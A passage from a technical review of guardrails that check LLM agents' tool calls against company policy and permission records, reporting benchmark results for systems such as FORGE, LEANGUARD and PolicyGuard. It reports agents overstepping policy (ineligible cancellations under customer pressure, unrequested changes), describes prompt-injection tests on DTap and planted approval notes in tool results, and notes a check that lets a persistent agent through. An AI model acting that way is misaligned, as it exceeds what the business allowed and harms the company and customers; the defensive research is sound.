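Li and colleagues tested the problem by changing permissions while an agent framework was running a task. In each run, the system recorded the initial permission and started the task. The researchers changed a permission before the result came back. The system then had to decide whether to publish. They used two agent frameworks, two storage systems and three checker designs, for a total of 24 runs.

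In 12 runs, the change removed the permission that the publication depended on, and the checkers blocked every publication. In the other 12, the change affected something unrelated, and every publication went ahead exactly once. The unrelated changes are important to the test because a checker that blocked every publication after any change would have passed the first 12 runs. In a large organisation, where people are always changing permissions, such a checker would block nearly all work.

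These runs followed a script, with fixed content and one change at a chosen point. They did not include several administrators making changes at once or a crash halfway through a change. The perfect score shows that the design handles the planned cases, but it can't be used to estimate how often a deployed system would fail.

The three checkers were WTB, an independently written database guard, and an adaptation of an existing research system called Continuity. All three passed every run, so the protection comes from checking the right records at the right time, and a company could build it in several ways.

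#### Permission withdrawn and then restored

A guardrail that checks a permission twice and compares the results can still miss a change between the checks. Suppose an agent has permission at 2:00, loses it at 2:10 and gets it back at 2:20. A guardrail that checks at 2:00 and 2:30 finds that the agent has permission both times. But the administrator may have withdrawn the permission in order to cancel all work under way, and restored it only for new work.

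WTB handles this by numbering each period of permission. An approval from period 3 is no longer valid in period 4, although the agent has permission in both. To test this and other features, Li and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran each version through 120 scripted cases. Without the period numbers, six unauthorised publications went out, all after a permission had disappeared and come back. Removing the link between a result and the exact attempt that produced it let 12 through. Removing the rule that each approval works only once also let 12 through, because old requests could then go through again.

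The company should decide whether a restored permission revives old approvals. If an administrator removed the wrong person and corrected the mistake a minute later, blocking that person's work is a nuisance. But for payments or deletions, asking for a new approval is probably worth the trouble.

#### Closing the gap

The surest way to prevent a stale decision is to make the check and the action a single step. A database transaction can do this by grouping several reads and writes so that no other change happens between them. If the permissions and the published files are in the same database, one transaction can check the permission, mark the approval as used and publish the file. A revocation then either comes before the transaction and blocks publication, or comes after the file has been published.

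This doesn't work when the action happens in somebody else's system, such as a payment provider's. In those cases, WTB first reserves the action in its own database under a unique key, then sends the request. The receiving system checks the agent's authority again and carries out at most one action per key. If the reply gets lost, WTB looks up the key to find out what happened before trying again. When Li and colleagues removed this recovery step in their scripted cases, no unsafe action went through, but the system failed to complete six legitimate ones.

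However, the receiver has to cooperate. A payment provider may accept unique keys but have no access to the shop's internal permissions. If a manager withdraws the agent's refund rights just after the request leaves the shop, it will be too late to stop the refund. The shop can shorten this gap by checking permissions immediately before it sends the request, but it can't close the gap without the provider's help.

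### How Google handles permission changes

Large companies had to deal with stale permissions long before they had AI agents. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres et al., 2019) describes the system that stores and checks permissions for Google services including Drive, Calendar and YouTube. The system holds more than two trillion access lists and answers millions of checks per second.

Zanzibar keeps copies of its data in tens of data centres around the world so that it can answer quickly. A change in one place takes time to reach the others, so a nearby copy may be slightly out of date. Consulting the latest state for every check would avoid this, but it would require slow communication between continents, and connection failures would cause more checks to fail.

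Pang and colleagues call the resulting danger the "new enemy" problem. Alice removes Bob from a document's access list, then asks Charlie to add new material to the document. If Bob opens it and the nearest data centre still has the old list, he can read what Charlie wrote. This is worse than Bob briefly keeping access to the old text, which he could already read before Alice removed him.

Zanzibar solves this by attaching a time to the content. Just before Charlie saves his changes, the application gets a token, called a zookie, that encodes the current time, and stores it with the new version. Every later request to read that version includes the token, and Zanzibar must use permissions at least as recent as the token.

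If Alice removes Bob at 10:00:00 and Charlie's new version gets a token for 10:00:05, a copy of the permissions from 9:59:58 is too old to check that version. Zanzibar has to use a newer copy, which includes Bob's removal. The older copy is good enough for a document that nobody has edited since yesterday. Most checks can therefore use nearby data, and more than 95 percent finish within 10 milliseconds.

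Zanzibar checks the latest permissions when someone wants to edit a document, but it can use slightly older ones when someone only wants to read it. A similar division would suit AI agents. A guardrail could accept slightly old permissions when an agent looks up an order and require the latest ones when the agent issues a refund. Ten milliseconds is very little compared with the time a language model takes to write a reply, so speed is a weak reason to skip the check.

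Google also had to keep the service running almost all the time, because an application that can't get an answer has to refuse access. Pang and colleagues report availability above 99.999 percent over three years, or less than about five minutes of failure a year. A guardrail that blocks actions when it can't check permissions, but relies on a less reliable database, will block a lot of legitimate work whenever that database is down.

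Even Zanzibar leaves a small gap for edits. The permission check doesn't have to be in the same transaction as the edit, so Charlie could lose his editing rights after the check and still save his changes. The tokens don't prevent this, because they only guarantee that later readers are checked against the right access list.

Zanzibar lets applications avoid changing an access list based on an outdated copy. An application reads the list together with a special lock entry, prepares its change and submits it to be saved only if the lock entry has not changed since. If it has, the application rereads the list and starts again.

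A shop could treat refunds the same way by giving each order record a version number that goes up with every change. The payments service would then issue a refund only if the number still matched the one the guardrail had read. If another copy of the agent had refunded the order in the meantime, the number would be different and the guardrail would have to check again. But the service could still issue a refund after the customer's account had been frozen, unless the condition also covered the account record.

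## Airline and retail agents whose booking systems do not check the rules

In a popular test of customer-service agents, the airline's booking system carries out cancellations that the airline's policy forbids, so it doesn't protect the airline from its own agent. A shop whose payments service blocks second refunds is partly protected.

The test is part of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. An agent works for an invented company, and a second language model plays the customer. The agent gets a long written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database. At the end, a program scores the agent mainly on whether the database is in the right state. τ²-bench has 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 114 telecom tasks.

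*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) points out that the airline's policy warns the agent twice that the booking software does not check the cancellation rules. The retail tools are stricter and block repeats of an operation allowed only once per order.

### The cancellation rule clause by clause

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) translated the airline's policy into rules that a program can evaluate. In their version, a cancellation depends on six conditions.

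| Condition | Deciding fact | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Business class | Cabin on the booking | Reservation record |
| The airline cancelled a flight | Status of each flight | Flight records |
| Booked within the last 24 hours | Time of booking and time now | Reservation record and clock |
| Insured, with a covered reason | Insurance on the booking | Reservation record |
| | Reason, which must be health or weather | Conversation |
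| No flight already flown | Status of each flight | Flight records |
| Customer confirmed | Her agreement to the cancellation | Conversation |

Any one of the first four conditions is enough, but the last two must always hold. The agent may therefore cancel if

(business class, or airline cancellation, or booked within 24 hours, or insurance with a covered reason) and no flight flown and customer confirmed.

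The formula shows when the conversation matters. Suppose a customer wants to cancel an economy ticket because of a wedding. She booked it last week without insurance, and the airline is operating all her flights. Nothing she says can make this cancellation permissible, so a check that reads the record can refuse it however long she argues. Some of the benchmark's simulated customers do argue, asking repeatedly for an exception or describing the same reason in different words.

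If the customer has insurance, the outcome depends on her reason, which appears only in the conversation. If she says she is ill, the airline's database has nothing to test that against, so even a check with full access to the records has to accept her claim or require proof.

Checking the 24-hour condition requires the current time as well as the booking record, and an approval can become invalid if the customer takes ten minutes to confirm. The condition on flown flights is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues, working from the same policy, began with a similar rule but removed it because the benchmark's own model solutions cancel some reservations after a flight has departed.

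### How often agents break the rules

Agents in this test break the rules even though they have the policy in their instructions and can look up the cabin, the insurance and the flights with their own tools. The facts that decide whether an action is allowed are therefore less hidden than in the refund example, where the agent never queried the payments database.

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested an agent built on a model with 26 billion parameters. In the airline tasks, 234 of its 353 write calls (66.3 percent) broke the policy. A looser reading of the clause about customer confirmation lowers that share to 36.8 percent. With a gate that checked each call against rules extracted from the policy, only 3 of 116 write calls broke the policy. The agent also completed more tasks with the gate, despite making a third as many write calls.

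Zhang and colleagues counted only rule-breaking calls that can be identified from the database. Qwen3-235B made 26 in 100 airline conversations, while the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B made 7 in 200. A company therefore can't assume that a larger model needs less checking.

Turning a written policy into code is also error-prone. When Yu and colleagues had a language model extract rules, the instruction to identify the customer before any action became a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was identified. That included the tools for identifying customers, so no conversation could ever have got started. Their software looks for such defects automatically, and only 10 of the 79 candidate rules for the airline survived. (The next section discusses two other systems that turn policies into checks, PolicyGuard and ToolGuard.)

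### Airline rules from the conversation, retail rules from the records

Palumbo and colleagues tested stronger models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview). Their system, FORGE, keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and tool results that links each event to later events it may have influenced. Before a tool call runs, FORGE evaluates its rules against this graph. The rules are written in Datalog, a language for drawing logical conclusions from lists of facts.

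Many of the airline rules depend on the conversation. For example, FORGE blocks a booking with checked bags if the customer never asked for bags. The reservation database can't show whether the customer asked for them because the booking doesn't exist yet.

The retail rules depend more on the state of the company's systems. For example, a customer may want to return two orders, one paid for by credit card and the other through PayPal. Each refund must go to the payment method used for that order or to a gift card on the customer's profile. FORGE gets the original method from an earlier look-up of the order and compares it with the one in the proposed call.

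The division isn't clean, since retail changes also require the customer's confirmation and airline cancellations depend on the reservation record.

FORGE gets these records from the results of the agent's own tool calls. As in the refund example, a guardrail that depends on the agent's queries can miss whatever the agent didn't look up. FORGE's rules reduce this problem by blocking a cancellation until the agent has retrieved the reservation, and blocking most changes to an order until it has retrieved the order.

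FORGE's handling of confirmation in the airline tasks is weaker. It accepts a customer's agreement from anywhere earlier in the conversation, even if that agreement concerned a different reservation. If a customer agrees to change her flight to Boston, FORGE could treat that as confirmation to cancel her flight to Denver.

Each model attempted every task four times with FORGE and four times without it. With FORGE, average success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent on the airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent on the retail tasks. GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0 to 77.5 percent on the airline tasks, while Gemini fell from 82.5 to 81.0 percent.

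The airline improvement came from the cases where FORGE intervened. FORGE blocked at least one call in 33 of the 150 combinations of task and model. Success in those 33 rose from 38.6 percent without FORGE to 69.7 percent with it, while success in the other 117 stayed at 84.8 percent. FORGE returns the reason for each block, which seems to have given the agent a chance to correct itself.

FORGE blocked 93 airline calls, of which 42 would have cancelled ineligible reservations and 22 would have added bags nobody had requested. In retail it blocked 153 calls, including 24 that would have sent refunds to the wrong place. The retail gain may be smaller partly because the retail tools already reject some forbidden changes.

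However, task success is an imperfect measure of whether an agent followed the policy. Palumbo and colleagues searched the retail conversations run without FORGE for violations that the benchmark doesn't score. In 17 of them, the agent looked up product information before identifying the customer, and 13 of these received full marks. In three others, the agent changed an order's address after changing its items, which the policy forbids. The address tool allowed this, and all three received full marks because the database ended up in the right state.

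### How LEANGUARD decides on a call

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail that reads the database itself. It uses Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs.

When the agent proposes the call, LEANGUARD intercepts it and takes a snapshot of the relevant database records. It uses the snapshot to derive the facts the policy needs, such as who owns the reservation and whether the ticket is refundable. The agent can't supply these facts itself. If a tool result contains a planted note that the customer has already approved a payment, LEANGUARD doesn't count the note as evidence.

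It then applies three kinds of rule:

- A permit places the action in a class that the agent may perform at all.
- A requirement adds a condition, for example that the customer owns the reservation.
- A forbid blocks the action regardless of any permit.

The decision is

allow = at least one permit holds, and every applicable requirement holds, and no applicable forbid holds, and no rule produced an error.

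The τ²-bench policies contain no "forbid" rules because Sankar and colleagues wrote every prohibition as a requirement. A cancellation that breaks the airline's conditions therefore fails a requirement.

Some LEANGUARD rules concern earlier events. They can require that something happened at least once before, that a condition was true at the previous relevant event, or that a condition has remained true since some earlier event. A rule can also be limited to events about one reservation, so looking up the Boston booking doesn't meet a requirement to look up the Denver one.

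Suppose a rule allows a cancellation only if none of the flights has departed, and the database has no status for one of them. A program that treats "no record of departure" as "has not departed" will allow the cancellation. LEANGUARD instead treats the missing status as an error and blocks the cancellation.

If the call passes, LEANGUARD logs it before the tool runs, much as WTB reserves an action before sending it. This log entry, called a dispatch reservation, stays in place while the outcome is unknown, so the agent can't repeat a single-use action after a dropped connection. This is safer than retrying automatically, but a customer whose first attempt failed may have to wait until somebody finds out what happened.

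LEANGUARD also ties each customer confirmation to the exact action, its arguments, the details the customer saw and the state of the records at that moment. Each confirmation works only once. The agent therefore can't use a customer's agreement to change the Boston flight to cancel the Denver one, and it has to ask again if the relevant records change.

Sankar and colleagues proved that the program's decisions always match the formal meaning of its policy. If the snapshot is accurate and every consequential call goes through LEANGUARD, the agent can't make a change the policy forbids. The proof doesn't cover the translation of the English policy into Lean, which a language model drafted and people corrected. Nor does it cover the step from a free conversation to a record of consent. In the experiments, another language model read the dialogue in place of a confirmation screen, and it sometimes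 recorded consent incorrectly. One approval left out a limit the customer had placed on the payment.

### What LEANGUARD stopped

The experiment used five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, and each attempted all 278 tasks. Without LEANGUARD, the agents executed at least 33 data-changing calls that LEANGUARD's policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. Most of these calls either skipped an earlier step or didn't fit the current state of the record.

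Sankar and colleagues found the 33 calls by replaying finished conversations through the rules. The true number is probably much higher, because a replay can't establish whether the customer had consented. This limitation probably partly explains why Yu and colleagues found 234 violations in a smaller experiment.

LEANGUARD's design guarantees that no forbidden call runs, as the WTB gate's does, and none did. The calls that LEANGUARD stopped are therefore more informative. The table covers two sets of guarded runs. In the first, the agent received only a refusal, and in the second it also received the rule it had broken and a hint. LEANGUARD stopped 1,702 calls in total, some of which appear in more than one row.

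| Reason | Calls stopped | Main examples |
|---|---|---|
| Missing authority | 572 | No confirmation (338), or a record that belongs to someone else (268) |
| Invalid call | 551 | Telecom agents trying to use tools on the customer's own phone |
| Missing earlier step | 411 | Acting before identifying the customer or reading the record |
| Prohibited by the policy | 313 | Ineligible cancellations, flight changes and compensation |
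| Wrong state of the record | 157 | Returning an order that has not arrived |
| Technical fault | 72 | Prices with the wrong precision |

About a third of the stopped calls were invalid, and checking them against a list of the agent's tools would have caught nearly all of these. Identifying the 338 unconfirmed changes required the conversation. Only a check with access to the database could reliably have caught the 268 calls involving other people's records.

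A language model that judged the dialogues afterwards made the opposite mistake. Sankar and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B whether the agents had followed the policy, and it objected to 182 calls that LEANGUARD had allowed. In 37 of these cases, the decision depended on facts that the model couldn't see. For example, it objected when agents turned on roaming for customers whose records showed that they were abroad. A guardrail that judged the same way would have blocked those customers' requests.

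Another 71 objections concerned consent that LEANGUARD had on record. The judge may have been right about some of these, because the simulated confirmation screen made mistakes. Database access did not help LEANGUARD judge consent, since its record of consent also came from a model reading the dialogue.

Overall task success fell from 72.7 percent without LEANGUARD to 68.9 percent when the agent received only refusals. When the agent also received the rule and a hint, success was 70.9 percent, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Even with hints, retail success fell from 73.9 to 66.0 percent, while success rose by about 2.5 points in both the airline and the telecom tasks. In a repeated test of one model, retail success fell by 11.9 points. One possible cause of the retail loss is a LEANGUARD rule that allows only one modification per order, which is stricter than the benchmark's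 policy and stopped 158 calls.

Database access could also help an agent correct its mistakes. After the experiment, Sankar and colleagues used a program to search for permitted versions of 252 calls that had failed because of a wrong argument. It found one for 88, typically in about 2 milliseconds. In 64 cases, it redirected a refund to the order's original payment method. The agents never received these corrections during the test, so their effect on task success is unknown.

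### A read-only agent in DTap

Sankar and colleagues also tested LEANGUARD on DTap, a platform for attacking agents with malicious instructions. The attacker either puts the instructions in the request to the agent (a direct attack) or hides them in material the agent reads while it works (an indirect attack). The test covered seven areas, including travel, finance and medicine.

For this test, LEANGUARD let the agent read public data and the customer's own records but gave it no authority to change anything. The table shows success rates for attacks and for harmless tasks.

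| | Without LEANGUARD | With LEANGUARD |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Harmless tasks | 53.1% | 12.5% |

Most of the protection also blocked useful work. In travel, success on harmless tasks fell from 66.6 percent to zero because the agent could no longer book anything. The same restriction reduced direct attacks there to zero, but removing the booking tools would do the same. In medicine, LEANGUARD blocked even patient registration, and success on harmless tasks fell from 45.9 to 0.3 percent. Without the medical tasks, overall success on harmless tasks still fell from 60.2 to 24.3 percent.

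Telecom was the exception because its harmless tasks rarely required changes. The success rate on those tasks barely moved, from 75.1 to 75.3 percent, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent. A read-only agent is a good choice for a help desk that only answers questions. The experiment doesn't show how well LEANGUARD would separate good bookings from bad ones if the agent could make bookings.

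In all 289 attacks that got past LEANGUARD, the agent changed no records. It either used no tools or only read data, and the harm was in what it wrote to the user. In one type of attack, it gave the user a false bill amount. A guardrail on tool calls can't stop this, even if it has access to the correct amount.

### Showing the record or enforcing it

A company could show the agent the relevant records and trust it to act on them. Zhang and colleagues compared this approach with stronger ones in a simulated purchasing project. The user asks for steps such as choosing a supplier or placing an order, often out of sequence. Some steps depend on others, and the user cancels one halfway through. The agent must not repeat a finished step unless told to.

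The first version of the agent had only the conversation. The second also received an exact checklist of which steps were done, blocked or cancelled. In the third, software worked out what the state meant for the current request and gave the agent a directive, such as "do this step now" or "do not repeat it". The fourth received the same directives, and a gate also blocked any step that was finished, cancelled or still waiting for another step.

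The table gives the share of projects that Qwen3-235B completed without a single error, over 128 projects with ten steps each.

| What the agent had | Main scoring | Lenient scoring | Main scoring, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Exact checklist | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Directives | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Directives and enforcement | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

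In one project, the user mentioned a finished step again under a new order number but didn't ask the agent to redo it. The checklist marked the step as done, and the agent acknowledged this in its reply but then performed the step again. The models that proposed unauthorised publications made a similar mistake, even though they could see the receipts.

The main scoring makes the checklist look worse than it was. An agent performs a step by writing a code and an order number, and this scoring counts the step as performed even when the agent only quotes them while refusing. The lenient scoring ignores such quotes and raises the checklist's result to 0.79. Reasoning before each reply also narrowed the differences, and the last column shows no statistically clear gap between neighbouring versions.

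A gate can enforce rules reliably only if its state is accurate. When Zhang and colleagues introduced an average of 0.8 errors per project into the gate's state, success fell from 0.98 to 0.72. At 6.5 errors per project, it fell to 0.06. An agent might notice an error in a checklist, but it can't take a step that a faulty gate blocks, even if it notices the error.

The gate also depends on the software matching each request to the step the user means. After another model reworded the requests, the software still matched about 97.7 percent of them correctly, but success with the gate fell from 1.00 to 0.78 on the projects in that test. A project has 44 turns, so even a small error rate per turn causes many projects to fail.

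#### The same comparison on airline bookings

Zhang and colleagues then built a similar comparison for the airline in τ²-bench, with 16 rules that a program could check against the database. One version of the agent received the relevant database facts and the actions they ruled out whenever it looked up or changed a record. Another received a warning when it proposed a forbidden change, but the change went through if it repeated the call. A third had a check that always blocked forbidden changes. Qwen3-235B attempted each of the 50 tasks twice per version.

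| Version | Tasks completed | Forbidden changes executed |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.39 | 26 |
| Facts shown | 0.52 | 4 |
| Warning that the agent can override | 0.49 | 8 |
| Gate | 0.54 | 0 |

Displaying the facts produced nearly all of the gain in completed tasks, and the three kinds of help differ too little to rank on that measure. They differ more in the forbidden changes that remained. Six of the eight changes that got past the warning were ineligible cancellations, usually after pressure from the customer. In one conversation, the agent acknowledged that the reservation didn't qualify but cancelled it as a "goodwill gesture" because the customer claimed that a colleague had promised the cancellation.

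Showing the record may be enough for an airline that mainly wants its agent to be more helpful. If a wrong cancellation is expensive or irreversible, the gate is worth adding because it prevents the agent from giving in to a persistent customer.

The gate made no clear difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which completed 73.0 percent of its tasks without it and 75.5 percent with it. In just 3.5 percent of conversations, the model broke a rule that the gate could check. Most of its wrong changes were actions the rules allowed but with the wrong details, such as the wrong flight or passenger. The gate can't catch a change to the wrong flight because the record shows whether a customer may change her flight, but not which flight she wants.

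Checking account records had a similar limit in the telecom tasks. In 54 percent of those conversations, Qwen3-235B made changes that weren't in the reference solutions, often by turning on roaming that nobody had requested. The account records allowed all of these changes, so a gate that read only the records would not have stopped them.

#### When enforcement made things worse

Enforcement did harm in PM-Bench, a test in which an agent must remember tasks over a simulated week. Each task becomes due at a set time or after an event, which the agent often has to recognise from a short description. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to decide which tasks were due, and one version of their gate blocked any task the model hadn't recognised as due.

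The benchmark's score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed tasks and wrong ones. Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.63 with only the conversation and 0.72 with a list of its tasks and what each was waiting for. With the gate it scored 0.55. The gate refused about 22 choices per run, about 17 of which were correct. With a more limited gate, which blocked only tasks that the record listed as finished or cancelled, the model scored 0.66. This was still lower than with the list alone, partly because the software sometimes matched the agent's choice to the wrong task in the record.

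## Guardrails given the dialogue, the records or both

A guardrail may not need its own database access if the agent has already looked up the record, because the result then appears in the transcript. FORGE gets its records this way.

Results from *LatentRiskBench* (2026) support this objection. The benchmark tests business agents on violations that nobody could recognise from the final call alone, because the evidence is in earlier steps. A check given only the final call caught 9 percent of them, while one also given the state built up over those steps caught 96 percent. But the benchmark deliberately uses violations of this kind, so it doesn't show how often agents look up the evidence a guardrail needs.

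### Checks built on the agent's own look-ups

*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that relies entirely on such look-ups. Whenever a read-only tool call succeeds, ordinary code copies the result into a ledger under a fixed address, such as `orders.1234`. Before each reply, the agent sees the whole ledger alongside the conversation.

Before a writing call runs, a gate checks it against the ledger using developer-written rules, 12 for retail and 10 for the airline. For example, a returned order must belong to the customer and have arrived. The gate then allows the call, sends it back with an explanation, or refuses it. This requires no extra call to a language model.

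The ledger is meant for agents that find the right facts and then lose track of them. In one example, an agent looks up a reservation that doesn't qualify for cancellation and later cancels it anyway.

Uddin and colleagues tested the system on the three τ²-bench domains and on 20 telehealth tasks. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded without and with the ledger.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Telehealth |
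|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 69.0 → 74.0 | 57.5 → 70.6 | 90.8 → 76.5 | 15.0 → 25.0 |
| GLM-5 | 66.5 → 76.0 | 61.0 → 67.1 | 80.3 → 75.9 | 20.0 → 27.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 61.5 → 63.0 | 33.6 → 58.1 | 81.8 → 74.8 | 18.8 → 28.8 |

The gate had no rules for telehealth, so any improvement there came from showing the agent the ledger. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that displaying the facts produced most of the gain in completed tasks on airline bookings.

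With the ledger, all three models succeeded less often on telecom tasks. In that domain the customer can also change the shared records during the conversation, and the ledger keeps the old version until the agent reads them again. Stale entries could explain part of the drop. However, two of the three models were more consistent with the ledger and succeeded in all four attempts at more telecom tasks than without it.

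JevAct, the system in *Think Before You Act* (2026), checks some rules against the agent's look-ups and others against the conversation. A language model first translates the policy into Python functions and yes-or-no questions. When the agent proposes a call that would write data, the functions calculate dates, amounts and counts from earlier tool results. A second model, Kev, answers the questions that depend on the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for this action. Kev returns probabilities instead of text, and an answer counts as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5 percent or less.

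The share of telecom tasks that agents solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points across eight models. For Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 39.5 to 80.7 percent. These gains probably had little to do with records, because JevAct has a separate check for telecom that stops agents from giving up before they have tried the required troubleshooting steps.

The airline results are a better test of the check on writing calls because it was the only check running there. Four of six models improved on the same measure and two got worse. With Opus 4.6, the check sent back only about 12 proposals in 150 conversations, so it had few chances to help.

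After sending back two proposed calls, JevAct also lets the agent's next one through unchecked. This prevents a faulty check from blocking the agent forever, but it also means that an agent that keeps trying can get a forbidden call through.

JevAct's filter for bad questions carries a similar risk. During development, it drops any question for which Kev confidently reports a violation on more than 10 percent of a tool's calls. This removed 17 airline questions. Some were probably badly worded, but the filter would also remove a good question about a rule that agents often break.

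### Look-ups that agents skip

A customer tells an airline agent that she booked this morning and wants to cancel. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours, so the agent cancels without looking at the reservation. If she told the truth, the database ends up in the right state and the agent gets full marks on the benchmark. If she had booked last month, the cancellation would have broken the policy, and a guardrail that reads only the transcript would have had no booking date to check her claim against.

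In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents reach the correct outcome without looking up the information needed to check the policy. They replayed each tool call that changed data in finished airline conversations through a program that checks it against the policy. Whenever the program needed a record, they searched the earlier tool calls for one that had returned the same information. If they found none but the task still ended correctly, they counted a near miss. Any tool that returned the information counted, so an agent could find a flight's status through a general search.

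The search seems accurate. One of the researchers labelled about 400 conversations by hand, and the version they chose agreed with every label.

| Model | Conversations with a writing call | Near misses among them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 chat | 98 | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97 | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 12.1% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 93 | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 144 | 8.4% |

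GPT-5 chat had the most near misses but the fewest violations, in 12 percent of its conversations. A company that counted only violations would have picked it as the safest of the six models, although it was the most likely to act on unchecked information and still reach the right outcome. Skipped look-ups are probably more common than the table shows, because conversations that ended wrongly don't count as near misses.

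If the agent skips a look-up, the record is missing from LedgerAgent's ledger. The gate sends the call back if a rule requires explicit evidence. Otherwise it doesn't treat the missing record as a violation, so the call can run. LEANGUARD is stricter and blocks a cancellation when the flight's status is missing.

Agents also relied on the wrong record. Before changing a flight, an agent should check the customer's profile for a valid payment method. In several near misses, the agent instead used the payment method from the original reservation, which the customer may have since removed. A guardrail reading the transcript would see the reservation's payment method but not the profile needed to check whether that method is still valid.

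Even the right record can be out of date. LedgerAgent's entries have no expiry time, so an order that the agent read at 2:00 is still in the ledger at 2:30. The ledger also doesn't record the results of write calls, so after the agent changes an order, the ledger shows the old version until the agent reads the order again.

The objection is partly right, because the transcript often contains the record and a guardrail that uses it can prevent mistakes. But in this test, agents made roughly one in ten of their successful-looking changes without a look-up that the policy required. A second check would be most useful in those cases.

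### What ToolGuard can read

A guardrail can avoid this dependence by looking up the records itself. ToolGuard, which supplied the checking program for the near-miss study, does this. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model assigns each policy rule to the tools it restricts and writes examples of permitted and forbidden calls. The model turns the examples into tests, then writes Python code and revises it until it passes or the attempts run out. When the agent later tries to cancel a reservation, the code fetches the reservation and compares the booking time with the current time.

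Two 2026 papers by other researchers, Kang, Yu and Hwang, disagree about whether ToolGuard can also read the conversation. *POLICYGUARD* lists it as a system that sees only the arguments of the call, while the later *POLICYGUIDE* says it can use conversation history.

In the original paper by Zwerdling and colleagues, each ToolGuard check receives the call's arguments, the earlier messages and access to read-only tools, so it can use both the dialogue and the records. The messages can show, for example, whether the customer confirmed a cancellation.

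Kang and colleagues tested a more limited version of ToolGuard, whose checks they report received no chat history. They also counted 7 to 10 database look-ups by ToolGuard in each conversation that required a change, so "arguments only" is too narrow a description. Their experiment compares a guardrail that has the records but no dialogue with one that has the dialogue.

### PolicyGuard against ToolGuard

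PolicyGuard, the guardrail given the dialogue, is a second language model that checks each tool call that writes to the database before the call runs. It receives the policy, a checklist for the tool and the full conversation. The conversation includes the results of the agent's look-ups, which are PolicyGuard's only access to the database. PolicyGuard marks each requirement as met or not met. If any requirement is not met, it blocks the call and sends the agent the next step, such as offering travel insurance and waiting for an answer.

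Kang and colleagues tested both guardrails on the 50 airline tasks. The agent should refuse in 24 of these and make a change in the other 26. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed in all four attempts.

| Agent | Guardrail | Refusals (of 24) | Changes (of 26) | Total (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | None | 18 | 5 | 23 |
| | ToolGuard | 21 | 5 | 26 |
| | PolicyGuard | 24 | 5 | 29 |
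| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 23 | 13 | 36 |
| | ToolGuard | 24 | 5 | 29 |
| | PolicyGuard | 24 | 15 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| | ToolGuard | 19 | 3 | 22 |
| | PolicyGuard | 24 | 6 | 30 |

Sonnet's total fell by seven tasks, or 14 points, with ToolGuard. The guardrail led to one more refusal and eight fewer legitimate changes. It blocked 78.5 percent of Sonnet's writing calls, compared with 37.1 percent for PolicyGuard.

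Zwerdling and colleagues had reported that ToolGuard raised the success rate from 45.0 to 68.5 percent of attempts on 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something forbidden. A guardrail that blocks too much can still do well on such tasks, so the test could not have revealed the loss seen with Sonnet.

Some of ToolGuard's false blocks may come from bugs rather than the missing dialogue. When Zwerdling and colleagues ran generated checks against 61 hand-written tests, the best model's code passed an average of 82 percent. Failures were more common on permitted calls because faulty code often crashed before approving them. ToolGuard's error messages also gave the agent less help than PolicyGuard's advice. The gap between the two guardrails therefore reflects the quality of the code and feedback as well as access to the dialogue.

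#### Removing the dialogue

In another test, Kang and colleagues used a simpler version of PolicyGuard, without the checklist, and removed the messages between the customer and the agent but kept the policy and the tool history. GPT 5.4 made 104 attempts at tasks that required a legitimate change, and the verifier allowed none of the changes.

With the messages restored, 26 percent of the attempts succeeded. Success on the refusal tasks was slightly higher without the messages (99.0 percent, compared with 95.8 percent with them), as expected when the verifier approves nothing.

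The result is so extreme because the airline requires the customer's explicit confirmation before a change to her booking, and a verifier that can't read her messages will never find that confirmation. Hiding the dialogue from the verifier would do much less harm at a company that asks for confirmation only on large payments.

This verifier had the opposite blind spot from the guardrail in the refund example, which read every message but no database.

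#### Does PolicyGuard make agents look things up?

A guardrail without database access can still require the agent to read a record before acting, as PolicyGuard does. With Sonnet, the share of executed changes that lacked a required look-up fell from 14.7 to 4.2 percent. With GPT 5.4, it fell only from 33.8 to 29.1 percent.

Agents score worse on the same measure with ToolGuard, and Sonnet's share rises to 35.5 percent. However, the measure counts only the agent's own look-ups, and ToolGuard fetches records separately, so it may have verified many of the changes that count against it.

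PolicyGuard also does little about mistakes that happen before the agent tries to change the database. It raised the number of completed tasks from 68 to 69 of 114 in retail, and from 22 to 23 of 114 in telecom. Its successor, PolicyGuide, tracks which steps each request still needs and advises the agent after every customer message. That raised the telecom total to 70. Much telecom work is telling customers what to try on their phones, so a guardrail that checks only database changes may never run.

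### Why consent belongs to the dialogue

PolicyGuide accepts facts about a customer's eligibility only if a tool result confirms them, but it accepts her choices and consent when she states them in a message.

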